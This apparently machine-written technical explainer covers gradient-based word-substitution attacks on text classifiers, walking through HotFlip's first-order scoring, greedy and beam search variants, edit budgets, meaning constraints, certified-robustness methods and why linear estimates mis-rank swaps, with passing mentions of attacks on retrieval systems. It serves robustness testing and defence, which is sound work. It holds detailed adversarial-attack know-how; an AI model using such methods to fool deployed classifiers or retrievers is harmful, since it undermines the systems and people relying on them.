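# Why gradient-based word-substitution attacks on text classifiers fail under edit budgets

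## How a gradient attack chooses word swaps, and what its failure can mean

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. A gradient-based word-substitution attack tries to make the classifier err by replacing a few words, using the classifier's derivatives to choose which words to replace and with what. The attack succeeds if the classifier's label changes but a human reader would still give the text its old label. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example. The attack is white-box because the attacker needs the classifier's parameters, whereas a black-box attacker can only submit texts and read the outputs.

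Developers run these attacks on their own models to measure robustness. When the attack may change only a few words, it often fails to find an adversarial example. The classifier may be robust, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example that exists. To tell which, we need to know what the attack computes.

### From text to label

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives recognising a face and sorting mail as everyday examples of classification. The usual tool for assigning fixed labels to text is still a fairly small encoder, a network such as BERT that turns text into vectors. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned encoders matched or beat prompted large language models in accuracy on every benchmark tested, at a tenth to a hundredth of the inference cost.

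Such a classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in some models, single characters. A lookup table $E$ holds one vector, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary, so a text of $n$ tokens becomes a sequence of vectors $e_1, \dots, e_n$. The network's layers then combine these vectors. BERT and its relatives put a marker token at the start of the text, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this token's final vector represents the whole sequence. A small extra layer, the classification head, turns that vector into one number per label. The classifier predicts the label with the largest of these numbers, which are called logits and written $z_1, \dots, z_C$.

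Two quantities measure how close the classifier is to an error. The margin is the true label's logit minus the highest other logit,

$$m = z_y - \max_{c \neq y} z_c ,$$

and the prediction changes when it falls below zero. The loss is $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives the true label after rescaling the logits to sum to one. With two labels the loss and the margin carry the same information, since $L = \log(1 + e^{-m})$. A margin of 4 means a loss of about 0.018, and the attacker has to push the loss past $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ to change the label. With more labels the link is looser: a swap can raise the loss by lifting several losing labels without bringing any of them above the true one.

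Training differentiates the loss with respect to the model's weights, while the attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input embeddings. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} L$ has the same dimension as the embedding at position $i$ and gives the rate at which the loss changes as each coordinate of that embedding changes. One backward pass computes this gradient for every position. However, the attacker can only move to the embeddings of actual tokens, and the nearest useful one may be some distance away.

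### Swaps, budgets and candidates

A swap replaces one word or token of the input with another. The edit budget $k$ is the largest number of positions the attacker may change in one input. Each position has a candidate set, which contains the replacements that satisfy every constraint on meaning and grammar. The budget and the candidate sets determine the search space, which is the set of all texts the attacker can produce by making at most $k$ permitted swaps in the original.

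With $N$ words and $M$ candidate replacements for each, there are $(M+1)^N - 1$ possible altered texts when there is no edit budget (Yoo and Qi, 2021, *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*). For 20 words and 10 candidates, that is about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$. A budget of two swaps cuts the number to 19,200, which a computer can check one by one. Checking every text soon becomes impractical as texts get longer and budgets get larger, and no efficient general method is known. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that finding the best set of at most a given number of replacements is NP-hard, even for some convex classifiers.

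Attackers therefore rely on heuristics. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, adopt a framework that splits any such attack into a goal, a set of transformations, a set of constraints and a search method. The search method needs a scoring function to estimate how each swap would change the loss. Any of these parts can fail while the others work as intended.

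### HotFlip, step by step

The standard gradient attack comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*. They write each token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every item in the vocabulary, a 1 at the token present and 0 elsewhere. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ then amounts to adding a vector with $-1$ at $a$ and $+1$ at $b$. The derivative of the loss along that vector estimates the effect of the swap:

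$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} .$$

Since the embedding is the one-hot vector multiplied by the lookup table, the chain rule turns this into a dot product between the input gradient and the difference of two embeddings:

$$s_i(a \to b) = (E_b - E_a)^\top \nabla_{e_i} L .$$

This is the first-order score. The exact score is the change in loss that the attacker measures by running the model on the swapped text. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, use the same formula against translation models and point out that the old token's term $E_a$ can be omitted when comparing candidates at a single position. The attacker needs the term when comparing scores across positions.

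Suppose the embeddings are (1.0, 0.5) for "good", (0.4, 0.3) for "decent" and (0.8, 0.6) for "fine", and the gradient of the loss at that position is (−2, 1). Replacing "good" with "decent" changes the embedding by (−0.6, −0.2), for a score of 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. Replacing it with "fine" scores 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the attack picks "decent". If the loss starts at 0.3, the estimated loss after the swap is 1.3, which is above the 0.693 at which a two-label classifier changes its prediction. But the actual increase might be only 0.2, which would bring the loss to 0.5 and leave the label unchanged.

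With greedy search, the whole attack runs as follows:

1. Run the classifier forward on the current text to get the loss, then backward once to get the gradient at every position.
2. Compute the first-order score of every permitted swap at every position that is still open.
3. Make the swap with the highest score and keep it.
4. Run the classifier on the new text. Stop if the label has changed or if $k$ swaps are spent; otherwise go back to the first step with the new text and a fresh gradient.

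*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) illustrates the loop with made-up figures for a review that praises a comedy. Replacing "best" with "finest" lowers the probability of the positive label from 0.91 to 0.30, and replacing "unpredictable" with "unforeseeable" lowers it to 0.08. An attacker who only needs to change the label would stop after the first swap.

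HotFlip is appealing because it takes little computation. Exactly scoring every single-token swap in a 20-token text, with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, would take about 600,000 forward passes at every step. HotFlip needs one forward pass, one backward pass and some fast dot products. Roth and colleagues point out that it assumes the loss is close to linear around the input and the other tokens stay fixed while a given token is assessed. They think that probably neither assumption holds in most cases, but observe that the search usually finds an adversarial example anyway.

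The method is also used outside classification. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies the same score and greedy loop to a language model's written reasoning, to degrade any student model trained on it.

### Variants

Many later attacks still use the gradient, but in a different way. The fastest version computes the gradient once and makes all the top-scoring swaps together. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this to generate training examples, flipping 20% of the characters in each text after one backward pass. Every swap after the first then relies on a gradient computed before the text changed. For their test-time attack they used beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising partial solutions at each step and adds up the scores along each path. Greedy search is the special case $b = 1$, and it did worse in their experiments.

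Other attackers use the gradient only to decide where to swap. Yoo and Qi rank words by the size of the gradient at their embeddings, $\lVert \nabla_{e_i} L \rVert_1$, averaging over the pieces when the tokenizer splits a word, and then try synonyms at the top-ranked positions. The older ranking method deletes each word in turn and reruns the model. Using the gradient ranking in TextFooler, a black-box attack, cut the running time from 17,268 to 8,760 seconds on 1,000 film reviews against a BERT classifier. But this ranking ignores the gradient's direction, so a position can rank high even when none of its candidates lies in a direction that raises the loss.

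A third group uses the gradient to shortlist candidates, then checks each one with the model. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), a method for finding prompts rather than attacking classifiers, uses the first-order score to shortlist tokens for one position and a forward pass on each to choose the best. Building the shortlist takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, so most of the computation goes into checking the candidates. Wallace and colleagues re-scored the top 50 tokens at each position because the linear estimate is imperfect. They found that a shortlist of at least ten or so was critical for strong results, which means the best swap was often on the list but not ranked first.

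Lei and colleagues showed how much the choice of variant matters by testing three methods on the same convolutional classifier with the same candidate words. When the methods could change up to 5% of the words in a Yelp review, choosing swaps by the first-order estimate alone succeeded on 4.2% of inputs, while greedy search with exact scores succeeded on 12.7%. Their own method, which picks five positions by gradient size and uses forward passes to test combinations of replacements there, succeeded on 20.7%. Roughly one review in six therefore had a permitted adversarial text that the pure gradient method failed to find. The exact gap is somewhat uncertain because the classifier kept a little random dropout on at test time, which the team suspected favoured methods that change several words per step.

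### The 2018 results

In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a CharCNN-LSTM, a network that reads words character by character through a convolutional layer and passes the results to a recurrent one. The network sorted news items into four topics. The attack used beam search with a width of 10 and could change up to 10% of the characters, but only if each resulting word was not already in the vocabulary. Using only character flips, it succeeded 98.16% of the time on the full test set, where any wrong label counted as a success regardless of the model's confidence.

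They then swapped words to attack a convolutional network that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The two words in a swap had to share a part of speech, and their embeddings had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8. Swaps could not involve stop words such as "the" or two forms of the same word. Under these rules, the attack produced 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the test sentences that the model had classified correctly. In one, changing "good" to "terrific" in an otherwise scathing sentence flipped the label.

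The roughly fifty-fold gap in success rates is not a controlled measure of how much harder word-level models are to fool, because the architecture and the task also changed between the experiments. The edit budgets differed too, since 10% of a 200-character news item is 20 flips, while the word-level attack was limited to one or two words. The most important difference is that a character could become almost any other character, while many words must have had few permitted replacements or none. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the 2% to their strict constraints, and they also suspect that character-level models are more brittle by nature. They report no exhaustive check of the permitted swaps, so 2% is a lower bound on the share of sentences that had an adversarial text within reach.

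The figure also doesn't show that gradient guidance is weak on words in general. *WADBERT* (2026) tested five attacks on a classifier that detects malicious web requests, and A2T-MLM was the strongest on both datasets. A2T-MLM is a variant of Yoo and Qi's attack that ranks words by gradient and takes replacements from a masked language model. The paper suggests the gradient ranking may explain this result, but the five attacks also differ in other ways.

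### What "not found" can mean

When an attack reports that it found nothing, there are six explanations to consider. More than one can hold for the same input.

- No permitted text changes the prediction. The classifier is then robust on this input, at this budget and with these candidates, and a larger budget or a looser candidate set could reverse the verdict. A failed heuristic search cannot establish this. It takes a check of every text in the search space, or a certificate, which is a proof that covers them all.

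- A working swap existed, but the first-order score ranked it too low. *ADAPT* (2026) tested the one-hot gradient estimate on prompts for a language model and found it biased towards certain common tokens, while it undervalued others that would have improved the objective.

- The gradient was close to zero at the input, although a full swap would have changed the output. This is gradient saturation. All the scores are then tiny, and their order may carry little information.

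- The scores were good but the search took a bad path. Some swaps work only in combination. Madsen and colleagues give the double negative as an example of an effect that a sequential greedy search would miss, since neither half need look promising alone.

- The model, or a defence around it, made its gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can arise from a component that has no usable derivative, or from randomness that makes the gradient point somewhere different on every run.

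- The code or the counting was wrong. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that four widely used attack libraries for continuous inputs such as images returned the last point of the search even when an earlier point had already fooled the model. A word-swap attack that checks the label only after its final swap has the same bug. Counting errors are more mundane. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 texts right and the attack flips 90 of those. The attack success rate, taken over correctly classified inputs, is 10%, and accuracy under attack, taken over all inputs, is 81%. A tester who divides the 90 flips by all 1,000 texts reports 9% and makes the model look slightly sturdier than it is.

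Pintor and colleagues built automatic warning signs for several of these faults, working with images, audio and malware rather than text. They caution that a stronger attack may succeed even when no warning sign appears.

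## What the edit budget and the permitted replacements leave to find

When Ebrahimi and colleagues limited HotFlip to one or two word swaps under strict rules, it found adversarial examples for only 2% of sentences, and they remark that such examples "are not abundant". Most of the other sentences may have had no adversarial example within those limits. How likely this is depends on how many texts the rules allow and how far any of those texts can lower the margin.

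### Counting texts and bounding the margin

Suppose a text has $n$ words and each has $M$ permitted replacements. An attacker who changes exactly $j$ words can choose the positions in $\binom{n}{j}$ ways and fill them in $M^j$ ways, so a budget of $k$ swaps gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \binom{n}{j} M^j$$

altered texts. With 20 words, 10 replacements each and $k = 3$, that is 200 + 19,000 + 1,140,000 = 1,159,200. Greedy search with exact scores would test at most 570 of them.

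Real candidate sets vary in size, and many are empty. If only 5 of the 20 words have replacements, with three each, the same budget of three swaps allows 15 + 90 + 270 = 375 altered texts. A tester can run all of them through the classifier in seconds.

A large search space can also contain no adversarial texts. Suppose that permitted swaps, alone or in combination, lower the margin by at most $d$ per swap. If the original margin is $m$, the margin after $k$ swaps is at least $m - kd$, so the label cannot change while $kd < m$. With a margin of 4 and $d = 1.2$, three swaps lower the margin by at most 3.6, so every attack with a budget of three must fail, however good its gradients. With four swaps the limit is 4.8, which exceeds the margin, so the bound no longer rules out a label change.

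The condition has to hold for sets of swaps. Trying each swap alone and taking the largest drop does not give $d$, because two swaps together may cause a larger drop than the sum of their separate drops.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, developed a way to compute such a limit for convolutional classifiers. Levenshtein distance here is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. They trained classifiers whose output can change by at most a fixed amount per edit, then used a single forward pass to calculate how many edits each prediction can withstand. On AG-News, a dataset of news items sorted by topic, they verified 38.80% of test texts against any one edit and 13.93% against any two.

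### What each constraint removes

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the constraints on an attack by whether they preserve meaning, grammar, character overlap with the original, or the appearance of unmodified text. In its Shakespeare example, changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" alters the meaning, while "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but looks tampered with. Attackers enforce these constraints with automatic rules, which reduce the search space in different ways.

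A threshold on embedding similarity removes replacements whose vectors point in too different a direction from the original word's. Attackers usually measure similarity in a "counter-fitted" space, where antonyms have been pushed apart, because ordinary word vectors often put "good" close to "bad". A part-of-speech rule then removes words of the wrong grammatical class, but it misses some: TextFooler has such a rule and still turned "a grating, emaciated flick" into "a grates, lanky flick".

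A sentence-similarity rule catches replacements that are reasonable synonyms in general but wrong in context, such as "gargantuan" for "great" in "great character interaction". An encoder turns the text into a vector before and after the change, and the rule rejects the new text if the two vectors differ too much. This can act as a second, hidden edit budget, because each additional swap tends to move the vector further from the original. A high similarity threshold may therefore end the search before the attacker has made $k$ swaps, especially in a short text.

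A rule against replacing stop words excludes their positions from the attack, which lowers $n$ in the formula. Many stop-word lists include "not", so the rule also blocks one of the shortest ways to reverse a sentence's meaning.

Letting each word change only once keeps its meaning from drifting through repeated substitutions. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) grouped words that were connected through chains of near neighbours. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in one group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Of the remaining words, 79% had no neighbours. An attacker allowed to keep replacing the same word could therefore turn "good" into "terrible" through steps that each look harmless. Jia and colleagues base each word's candidate replacements on the original text and forbid changing a word twice. Because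 the candidates are fixed, the ban on repeats removes no text from the search space, but it does stop an attack from revising a poor early choice.

### How much the constraints matter

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, measured how little these rules can leave for an attack to find. They attacked BERT classifiers trained on movie reviews and on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the constrained setting, a replacement had to have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.9. The altered text also needed a score of 0.9 on BERTScore, which measures similarity between texts.

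At that cosine threshold, the average word in their embedding space of 65,713 words has 0.72 neighbours. Words with any neighbours have 2.63 on average, so almost three-quarters of the vocabulary has none. The other two constraints shrink the candidate sets further. The "unconstrained" setting dropped all three but still limited the attacker to each word's 50 nearest neighbours.

| Method (movie reviews) | Success with constraints | Success without | Words changed without |
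|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 20.6% | 100.0% | 9.2% |
| Particle swarm search | 22.0% | 100.0% | 10.5% |
| Estimated gradients | 20.4% | 97.9% | 17.8% |
| Repeated random sampling | 17.3% | 98.7% | 37.5% |
| Farthest permitted neighbour | 12.3% | 78.3% | 27.1% |
| One random pass | 11.5% | 68.3% | 50.6% |

Repeated random sampling goes through the text several times, tries a random replacement at each position and keeps it if it helps. With constraints, it came within five percentage points of the best search method. The results on SNLI were similarly close, with 18.7% for repeated sampling and 19.9% for greedy search. These attacks are black-box, but a gradient attack would have had the same few texts to choose from. Such different methods most likely reached nearly the same level because most inputs had no adversarial text in the search space. The experiment does not prove this, since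 none of the methods searched the space exhaustively. Repeated sampling also had a small advantage, because Berger and colleagues let it change the same word more than once.

The comparison had no small fixed edit budget, which affects how to read the right-hand side of the table. Without constraints, repeated sampling changed 37.5% of the words, four times as many as greedy search. Under a budget of two or three swaps, many of those successful attacks would fail. Good guidance should therefore help most when candidate sets are large and the budget is small.

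Morris and colleagues measured how constraints affect the success of one attack, TextFooler. They first asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether an attack's changes preserved the text's meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28, which is close to "not sure", and an older genetic attack averaged 2.70. They then found the thresholds at which people on average agreed that the meaning had survived, which were 0.9 for word similarity and 0.98 for sentence similarity. They kept TextFooler's search method but applied these thresholds and added a grammar checker. On BERT classifiers for five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

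To see which rule was responsible, they removed one at a time:

| Dataset | All constraints | No grammar check | No sentence similarity | No word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 5.3% | 5.8% | 22.9% | 74.6% |
| IMDB | 13.9% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 87.1% |
| Movie reviews | 10.6% | 11.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% |
| MNLI | 14.3% | 15.4% | 44.4% | 82.7% |
| SNLI | 7.2% | 9.0% | 31.2% | 69.8% |

The word-similarity threshold has the largest effect on attack success. By comparison, replacing the greedy search with a genetic algorithm under the strict constraints raised success on movie reviews only from 10.6% to 12.0%, with about 160 times as many queries. Two testers using different constraints could therefore report success rates of 87% and 11% for the same classifier and search method. Even a well-known attack's settings can be unclear, since Morris and colleagues give TextFooler's word-similarity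 threshold as 0.5 and Berger and colleagues give it as 0.7.

### The case for strict constraints

Berger and colleagues conclude that the constraints are too strict for useful research on search methods. But looser constraints let attacks change the meaning of a text, and a classifier should change its answer when the meaning changes. In one example that Morris and colleagues collected, TextFooler changed a film review's praise from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, as many readers would have, but TextFooler counted this as a success.

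Such cases are common. In one example from *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". Five people labelled each of 5,581 altered texts from the collection, and only 67.6% of the texts clearly kept their original label. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) found that people tended to disagree that the swapped words preserved the meaning. It also found that using a masked language model's top 48 or 50 suggestions as candidates does not work without a further check on word similarity.

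*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had reported better results. Human labels for the original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time on movie reviews and 85% on SNLI, in samples of 100 each. These results conflict with those of Morris and colleagues partly because the two studies measured different things. A swap can change a review's meaning without changing whether the review is favourable. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls an adversarial text valid if people judge that it keeps the original's class label. That seems the right standard for testing a classifier, and a cosine threshold of 0.9 is only a rough proxy for it. The threshold will exclude some swaps that preserve the label and can admit others that change it. Morris and colleagues point out that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label if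 the task is to tell modern from early modern English.

Better word substitutions may be scarce. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people chose the substitutions after receiving explicit rules for what counted as valid. They needed only a handful of queries where algorithms may need thousands, but their examples were no better in quality. If people who understand the text cannot find better substitutions, part of the difficulty probably comes from the language rather than the algorithms.

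### What counts as one edit

The effect of a budget also depends on whether it counts tokens or words. Gradient attacks on BERT-like models score tokens, not whole words. If "unforeseeable" takes three tokens, an attacker with two token swaps cannot replace the whole word, while an attacker with two word swaps can replace it and one other word. HotFlip's score compares two embeddings at one position, so it does not directly apply when a three-token word replaces a one-token word and shifts everything after it. An attacker can avoid this by allowing only one-token replacements, but this leaves fewer candidates.

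Token swaps raise a further problem because the tokenizer may split the resulting text into different tokens from the ones the attack chose. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) gives the example of an attack that chooses "jui-" and "cy". Together they spell "juicy", which the tokenizer splits into "juic-" and "y", so the classifier receives a sequence that the attack never scored. The paper reports that such cases were rare and that the re-tokenized texts still fooled the model. All its accuracy figures are for re-tokenized text. A tester who doesn't re-tokenize may count a success on a token sequence that no written text produces.

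A percentage budget allows more swaps in longer texts. At 10%, a 20-word sentence allows two swaps, and a nine-word sentence allows none if the code rounds down. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 231 words for the film reviews in the IMDB dataset, so 10% allows 23 swaps. With ten candidates per word, a review of that length has about 2.7 million altered versions under a fixed budget of two swaps and more than $10^{54}$ under a 10% budget. Success rates at 10% on reviews and at two words on single sentences therefore come from very different tests.

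Some attacks measure the edit budget in characters instead of words. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) prefer character edits because a typo seldom changes a sentence's meaning, whereas one token-level attack changed the meaning in 56.5% of its outputs. Their attack fooled a BERT sentiment classifier on every input the classifier had originally got right, with 1.47 character edits on average. The rules on permitted edits matter here too. Against one defence designed to withstand misspellings, the attack succeeded on 0.96% of inputs when it followed five restrictions from earlier work, and on 98.09% when it dropped only the restriction to lowercase English letters.

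### Proving that nothing is there

A certificate can prove that the search space contains no adversarial example, even when the space is too large to check every text. The usual approach is to compute a worst case at least as bad as anything the attacker can reach. If the classifier's label stays the same in that worst case, no permitted text can change it.

Jia and colleagues use interval bounds to certify that no combination of permitted replacements can make the classifier mislabel a text. For each position, they find the lowest and highest value of each embedding coordinate across the original word and its permitted replacements. They then pass these ranges through the network layer by layer to bound the value of every unit and, finally, the loss. They certify the text if the upper bound on the loss still means a correct prediction.

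The boxes make this method fast, but they also make it fail to certify some safe texts. Suppose the margin is $3a - 2b - 0.3$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two embedding coordinates. The earlier embeddings for "good" (1.0, 0.5), "decent" (0.4, 0.3) and "fine" (0.8, 0.6) give margins of 1.7, 0.3 and 0.9, so none of these words changes the label. But the box also contains the point (0.4, 0.6), which matches no word and has a margin of −0.3, so the method cannot certify the text even though it is safe. The bounds are looser in deeper networks because the slack compounds across layers.

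Jia and colleagues trained their classifier to keep the bounds tight. On IMDB, their best convolutional network was certifiably correct on 74.2% of test reviews, and its accuracy under a genetic attack was 75.0%. The true worst-case accuracy must lie between those figures, so when the attack failed on this model, there was almost always no successful substitution to find. The guarantee covers changing every word at once, each to one of at most eight similar words that also pass a language-model check. A typical review has about $10^{31}$ such versions. Because the guarantee doesn't limit the number of swaps, it also holds for any smaller budget with the same candidates.

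This training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. The bounds are also of little use for models trained without it. An ordinary convolutional network kept 7.9% accuracy under the attack, but the method certified only 0.1%. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the intervals become too loose to use on BERT. Its own method certified 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp against word substitutions.

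Randomized smoothing avoids tracing bounds through the network. CERT-ED, the method of Huang and colleagues, makes many copies of a text, deletes each word of each copy at random with probability $p$, classifies the copies and takes a vote. If an attacker swaps $r$ words, the deletions remove all of them from a copy with probability $p^r$, and then it makes no difference whether the copy came from the original or the altered text. The attacker can therefore shift any label's share of the vote by at most $1 - p^r$, a bound that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also uses. In the worst case the leading label loses that much and the runner-up gains it, so the prediction is safe while the lead exceeds $2(1 - p^r)$.

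When 90% of the words are deleted and the vote is 95% to 5%, the lead is 0.90. Five swaps can reduce it by at most 0.82 and six by at most 0.94, so the certificate covers five swaps. At this deletion rate, even a unanimous vote could certify no more than six.

With RoBERTa as the underlying model, Huang and colleagues report a median certified radius of two words on AG-News and IMDB, six on spam detection and on one dataset of unreliable news, and eight on satirical news. Clean accuracy was 88.26% on IMDB and at least 92% on the other datasets. Each certificate holds with 95% confidence, because the method estimates the vote from samples, and it covers only the voting classifier, not the underlying RoBERTa model.

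CERT-ED covers a very different set of texts from the interval bounds. It allows only a few edits, but each can insert or delete any word or replace it with any other. This suits a question about a small edit budget and requires no synonym list. It may cover too much for sentiment classification, though, because a single edit can replace "good" with "bad", and a certificate that includes this edit guarantees that the classifier keeps its label even when the label should change. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning in such tasks. *SAFER* (2020) limits its certificate to synonyms by smoothing over random synonym replacements instead of deletions.

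Some results labelled as certified need a closer look. *CluCERT* (2025) extends smoothing to word substitutions on large language models, but its practical bound relies on an approximation and an independence assumption, which makes it weaker than a proof. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, derive a valid bound for convolutional networks and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. If the input embeddings move by $\delta$, an output $F$ changes by at most

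$$\sum_j A_j |\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j,l} B_{jl} |\delta_j| |\delta_l| ,$$

where $A$ limits the slope in each direction and $B$ limits how fast the slopes change. Training the network to keep both small makes it less sensitive to swaps. The permitted swaps are up to eight near neighbours for every word, again with no limit on how many words change.

Bouri and colleagues' main figure is 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted into ten topics. This is the share of 1,000 texts, all correctly classified by the convolutional network, on which a particle swarm attack failed. They do not report for how many texts the bound rules out a change of label. The network's clean accuracy was 63.3%, so if those 1,000 texts are typical of the ones it classifies correctly, its accuracy under this attack over all inputs is about 57%.

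## When the linear estimate ranks swaps wrongly

A gradient attack can miss a working swap that is within the rules and the budget if the first-order score ranks another swap higher. The score is a linear estimate of the change in loss, and its error depends on how much the loss curves between the old embedding and the new one.

### The error in a single swap

Write $\delta = E_b - E_a$ for the step from the old embedding to the new one. When only position $i$ changes, the exact score is

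$$L(e_i + \delta) - L(e_i) = \delta^\top \nabla_{e_i} L + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H_i\, \delta + R .$$

The first term is the first-order score. The second is the curvature term, which accounts for how the slope changes along the step, and $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at that position. $R$ is the remainder. Doubling the length of the step doubles the first term and quadruples the curvature term, so the first-order score is reliable only for short steps. But a swap can't be made shorter, and *CamoDocs* (2026), which describes an attack on systems that retrieve documents before answering, calls a token substitution a discrete jump in embedding space.

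In the earlier example, the gradient was (−2, 1), and the linear scores were 1.0 for "decent" and 0.5 for "fine". Suppose the loss has a second derivative of −4 in every direction and $R$ is zero. The step to "decent" has a squared length of 0.40, so its curvature term is ½ × (−4) × 0.40 = −0.8 and the actual rise in loss is 0.2. The step to "fine" has a squared length of 0.05, so its curvature term is −0.1 and the actual rise is 0.4. The attack picks "decent" because its linear score is higher, even though "fine" raises the loss twice as much.

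Computing the curvature term for every candidate would not help much, because each one requires extra differentiation. A single forward pass on the swapped text takes less compute and gives the exact score, including $R$.

### What a wrong order costs

With two labels, the loss and the margin rank swaps in the same order, and the margin makes it easier to see when the label changes. Take two swaps, again with $R$ at zero:

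| Swap | Predicted change in margin | Curvature term | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| B | −1.2 | −0.1 | −1.3 |

Ranking errors do the most harm at the smallest budgets, because a larger budget may let the attack make the better swap later. If the margin starts at 1.0 and the attack chooses swap A, the margin falls to 0.8 and the label stays the same. Swap B would have lowered the margin to −0.3 and changed the label, so at $k = 1$ the attack fails on a text that one swap could have flipped. At $k = 2$ the attack may still succeed. If B is at a different position and still lowers the margin by 1.3 after A, making it second takes the margin to −0.5.

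The order reverses here because the curvature terms for A and B differ by 1.9, while the predictions differ by only 0.8. An error common to all candidates would not change their order, so if curvature added 1.8 to both changes, A would still be the better swap.

The swap with the highest score tends to be one whose effect the linear estimate exaggerates. The exaggeration grows with the number of candidates, so it should be worse for an attack that scores 30,000 tokens than for one that scores ten synonyms.

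### Large and distant embeddings

The first-order score is the length of the step times the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between them. A replacement at distance 10 with a cosine of 0.1 therefore gets the same score as one at distance 2 with a cosine of 0.5. But the step to the distant replacement is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, and if the curvature is the same along both steps, its curvature term, which the score omits, is 25 times as large.

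A token with a long embedding can score highly at many positions even if it points only slightly along the gradient, because the dot product grows in proportion to the embedding's length. In BERT, much of that extra length has little effect because the model adds a position vector to each embedding and then normalises the result. *Faster-GCG* (2024) measured the agreement between gradient ranks and true loss ranks on a language model at 0.044, where 1 is perfect, and at 0.285 after adding a distance penalty.

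A few words can dominate the swaps that linear scores select. In *Make Text Unlearnable*, Li, Liu and Gao (2023) used first-order scores to choose one swap per text that would lower the loss, so that models trained on the texts would learn little from them. They took the best-scoring swap that met their constraints and did not check it with a forward pass. On AG-News, they dropped the similarity constraint because acceptable substitutes were hard to find, and five words then made up 88–100% of the replacements within each topic. On film-review sentences, where they kept the constraint, the top five made up 60–87% for each label. This pattern could arise because some embeddings score well almost everywhere or because the chosen words really do signal a label. Li and colleagues did not separate the two explanations.

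### Measuring the error

To measure ranking error, a tester runs the model on every permitted swap, or on a large sample, and compares the exact scores with the first-order estimates. A rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree, where 1 means they are identical. The correlation can be high even when the attack does badly. If the estimate correctly sorts 990 useless swaps but scrambles the order of the ten best, the correlation stays close to 1, but the attack will probably pick a swap other than the best one.

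A more direct measure is how often the best swap appears in the gradient's top 1, 10 or 50. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, measured this on dense retrievers, which find documents by comparing vectors. The gradient ranked the best token first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. An attack on a classifier can still succeed without the best swap, because several other swaps may also change the label. At $k = 1$, a tester should therefore take the texts where at least one swap changes the label and count how often the top-ranked swap does so.

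*ADAPT* examined where helpful swaps fall in the gradient's ranking, using prompts meant to activate particular internal features of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Among candidates drawn from the gradient's top 1,024, helpful swaps were nearly as common at one rank as at another, but the most helpful ones clustered near the top. A small improvement is little use to an attacker with one swap, so the gradient is more useful at small budgets than the even spread of helpful swaps suggests. The helpful tokens whose effect the gradient most underestimated were largely punctuation or formatting.

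None of these measurements comes from a text classifier. Lei and colleagues found that exact scores beat first-order ones on classifiers, but they did not measure the ranking itself. A study of one-word attacks provides more detailed evidence.

### One-word attacks on BERT

In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) paired every sentence with every vocabulary word and checked whether the word could change the classifier's label by replacing a single word in the sentence. At this stage they ignored meaning and fluency. They first tested every replacement on BERT classifiers, which took 197 GPU hours for AG-News and 115 for film reviews. For 90.9% of the news pairs and 83.8% of the film-review pairs, no replacement changed the label.

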